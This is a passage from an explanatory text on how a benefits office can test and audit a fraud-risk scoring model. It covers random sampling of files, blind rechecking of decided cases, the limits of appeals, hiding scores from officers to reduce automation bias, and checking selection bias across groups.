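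Testing takes a lot of work because somebody has to establish the truth in each case. At three hours a file, fully checking 400 randomly chosen files takes 1,200 hours. The benefits office could then estimate the overall error rate to within about five percentage points. But if one file in 20 belongs to a self-employed person, the sample contains only about 20 such files, and the estimate for that group could be off by more than 20 points. The office would have to check extra files from small groups to estimate their error rates more precisely.

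The office also cannot rely on its archive alone. Past officers checked the files that looked suspicious to them, so the archive contains little evidence about errors in files nobody suspected. The test therefore has to include files chosen at random.

### Rechecking decided cases

Conditions change after a test. Employers may switch to a new payroll form that covers five weeks instead of four, and officers may grow used to the score and stop opening files. To detect such changes, the office can regularly draw a random sample of decided cases and have another officer decide them again without seeing the original outcome.

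Appeals are no substitute for rechecking a random sample of decisions, because the people who appeal are not typical of everyone the office has decided about. The South African campaigners called the 99% rejection rate a red flag, but that figure could mean either that nearly all the original decisions were right or that the appeal body failed to correct wrong ones. Rechecking a random sample, with new evidence allowed, would show which. It would also cover people who never complained and could expose decisions whose letters cite a good reason that nobody had verified.

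Rechecking a sample of decisions helps few people directly. If the office suspends 5,000 payments a year and 10% of the suspensions are wrong, rechecking 200 will uncover about 20 mistakes and leave about 480. Publishing the error rate does not correct those, so the office has to look for what the 20 have in common and then search all 5,000 suspensions for the same fault.

### Deciding without seeing the score

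The office can also use the model to choose which files to check but hide the score from the officer who decides. She reads the claimant's file, compares the March figures and writes her decision with reasons. If she finds nothing, the payment continues, because she has no score of 0.7 to justify stopping it. Hiding the score removes the main source of automation bias and makes the reasons in the letter much more likely to be her own. Explaining the score can't do this, because it shows her the score.

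The officer will still guess that the model flagged the file, since it would not otherwise be on her desk. The office can mix in unflagged files, but if half of her files are unflagged, it needs twice as many officer hours to clear the same number of flags. The office also loses any information the model uses that she does not have. In the Dutch immigration experiment, people who decided alone got fewer cases right.

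A compromise is to have the officer record a provisional decision before she sees the score, then give a reason for any change. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but participants liked those designs least. The benefits office could also use the recorded changes to check how much the score influences decisions. If officers often switch to suspension after seeing a high score and can cite nothing new from the file, the score is deciding those cases.

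Hiding the score does not protect people from the selection itself. If the model flags foreign-born claimants twice as often, officers will examine them twice as often and find more of their mistakes, even if every decision is careful and correct. To detect this, the office has to compare how often it checks each group with that group's error rate in a random sample of payments.
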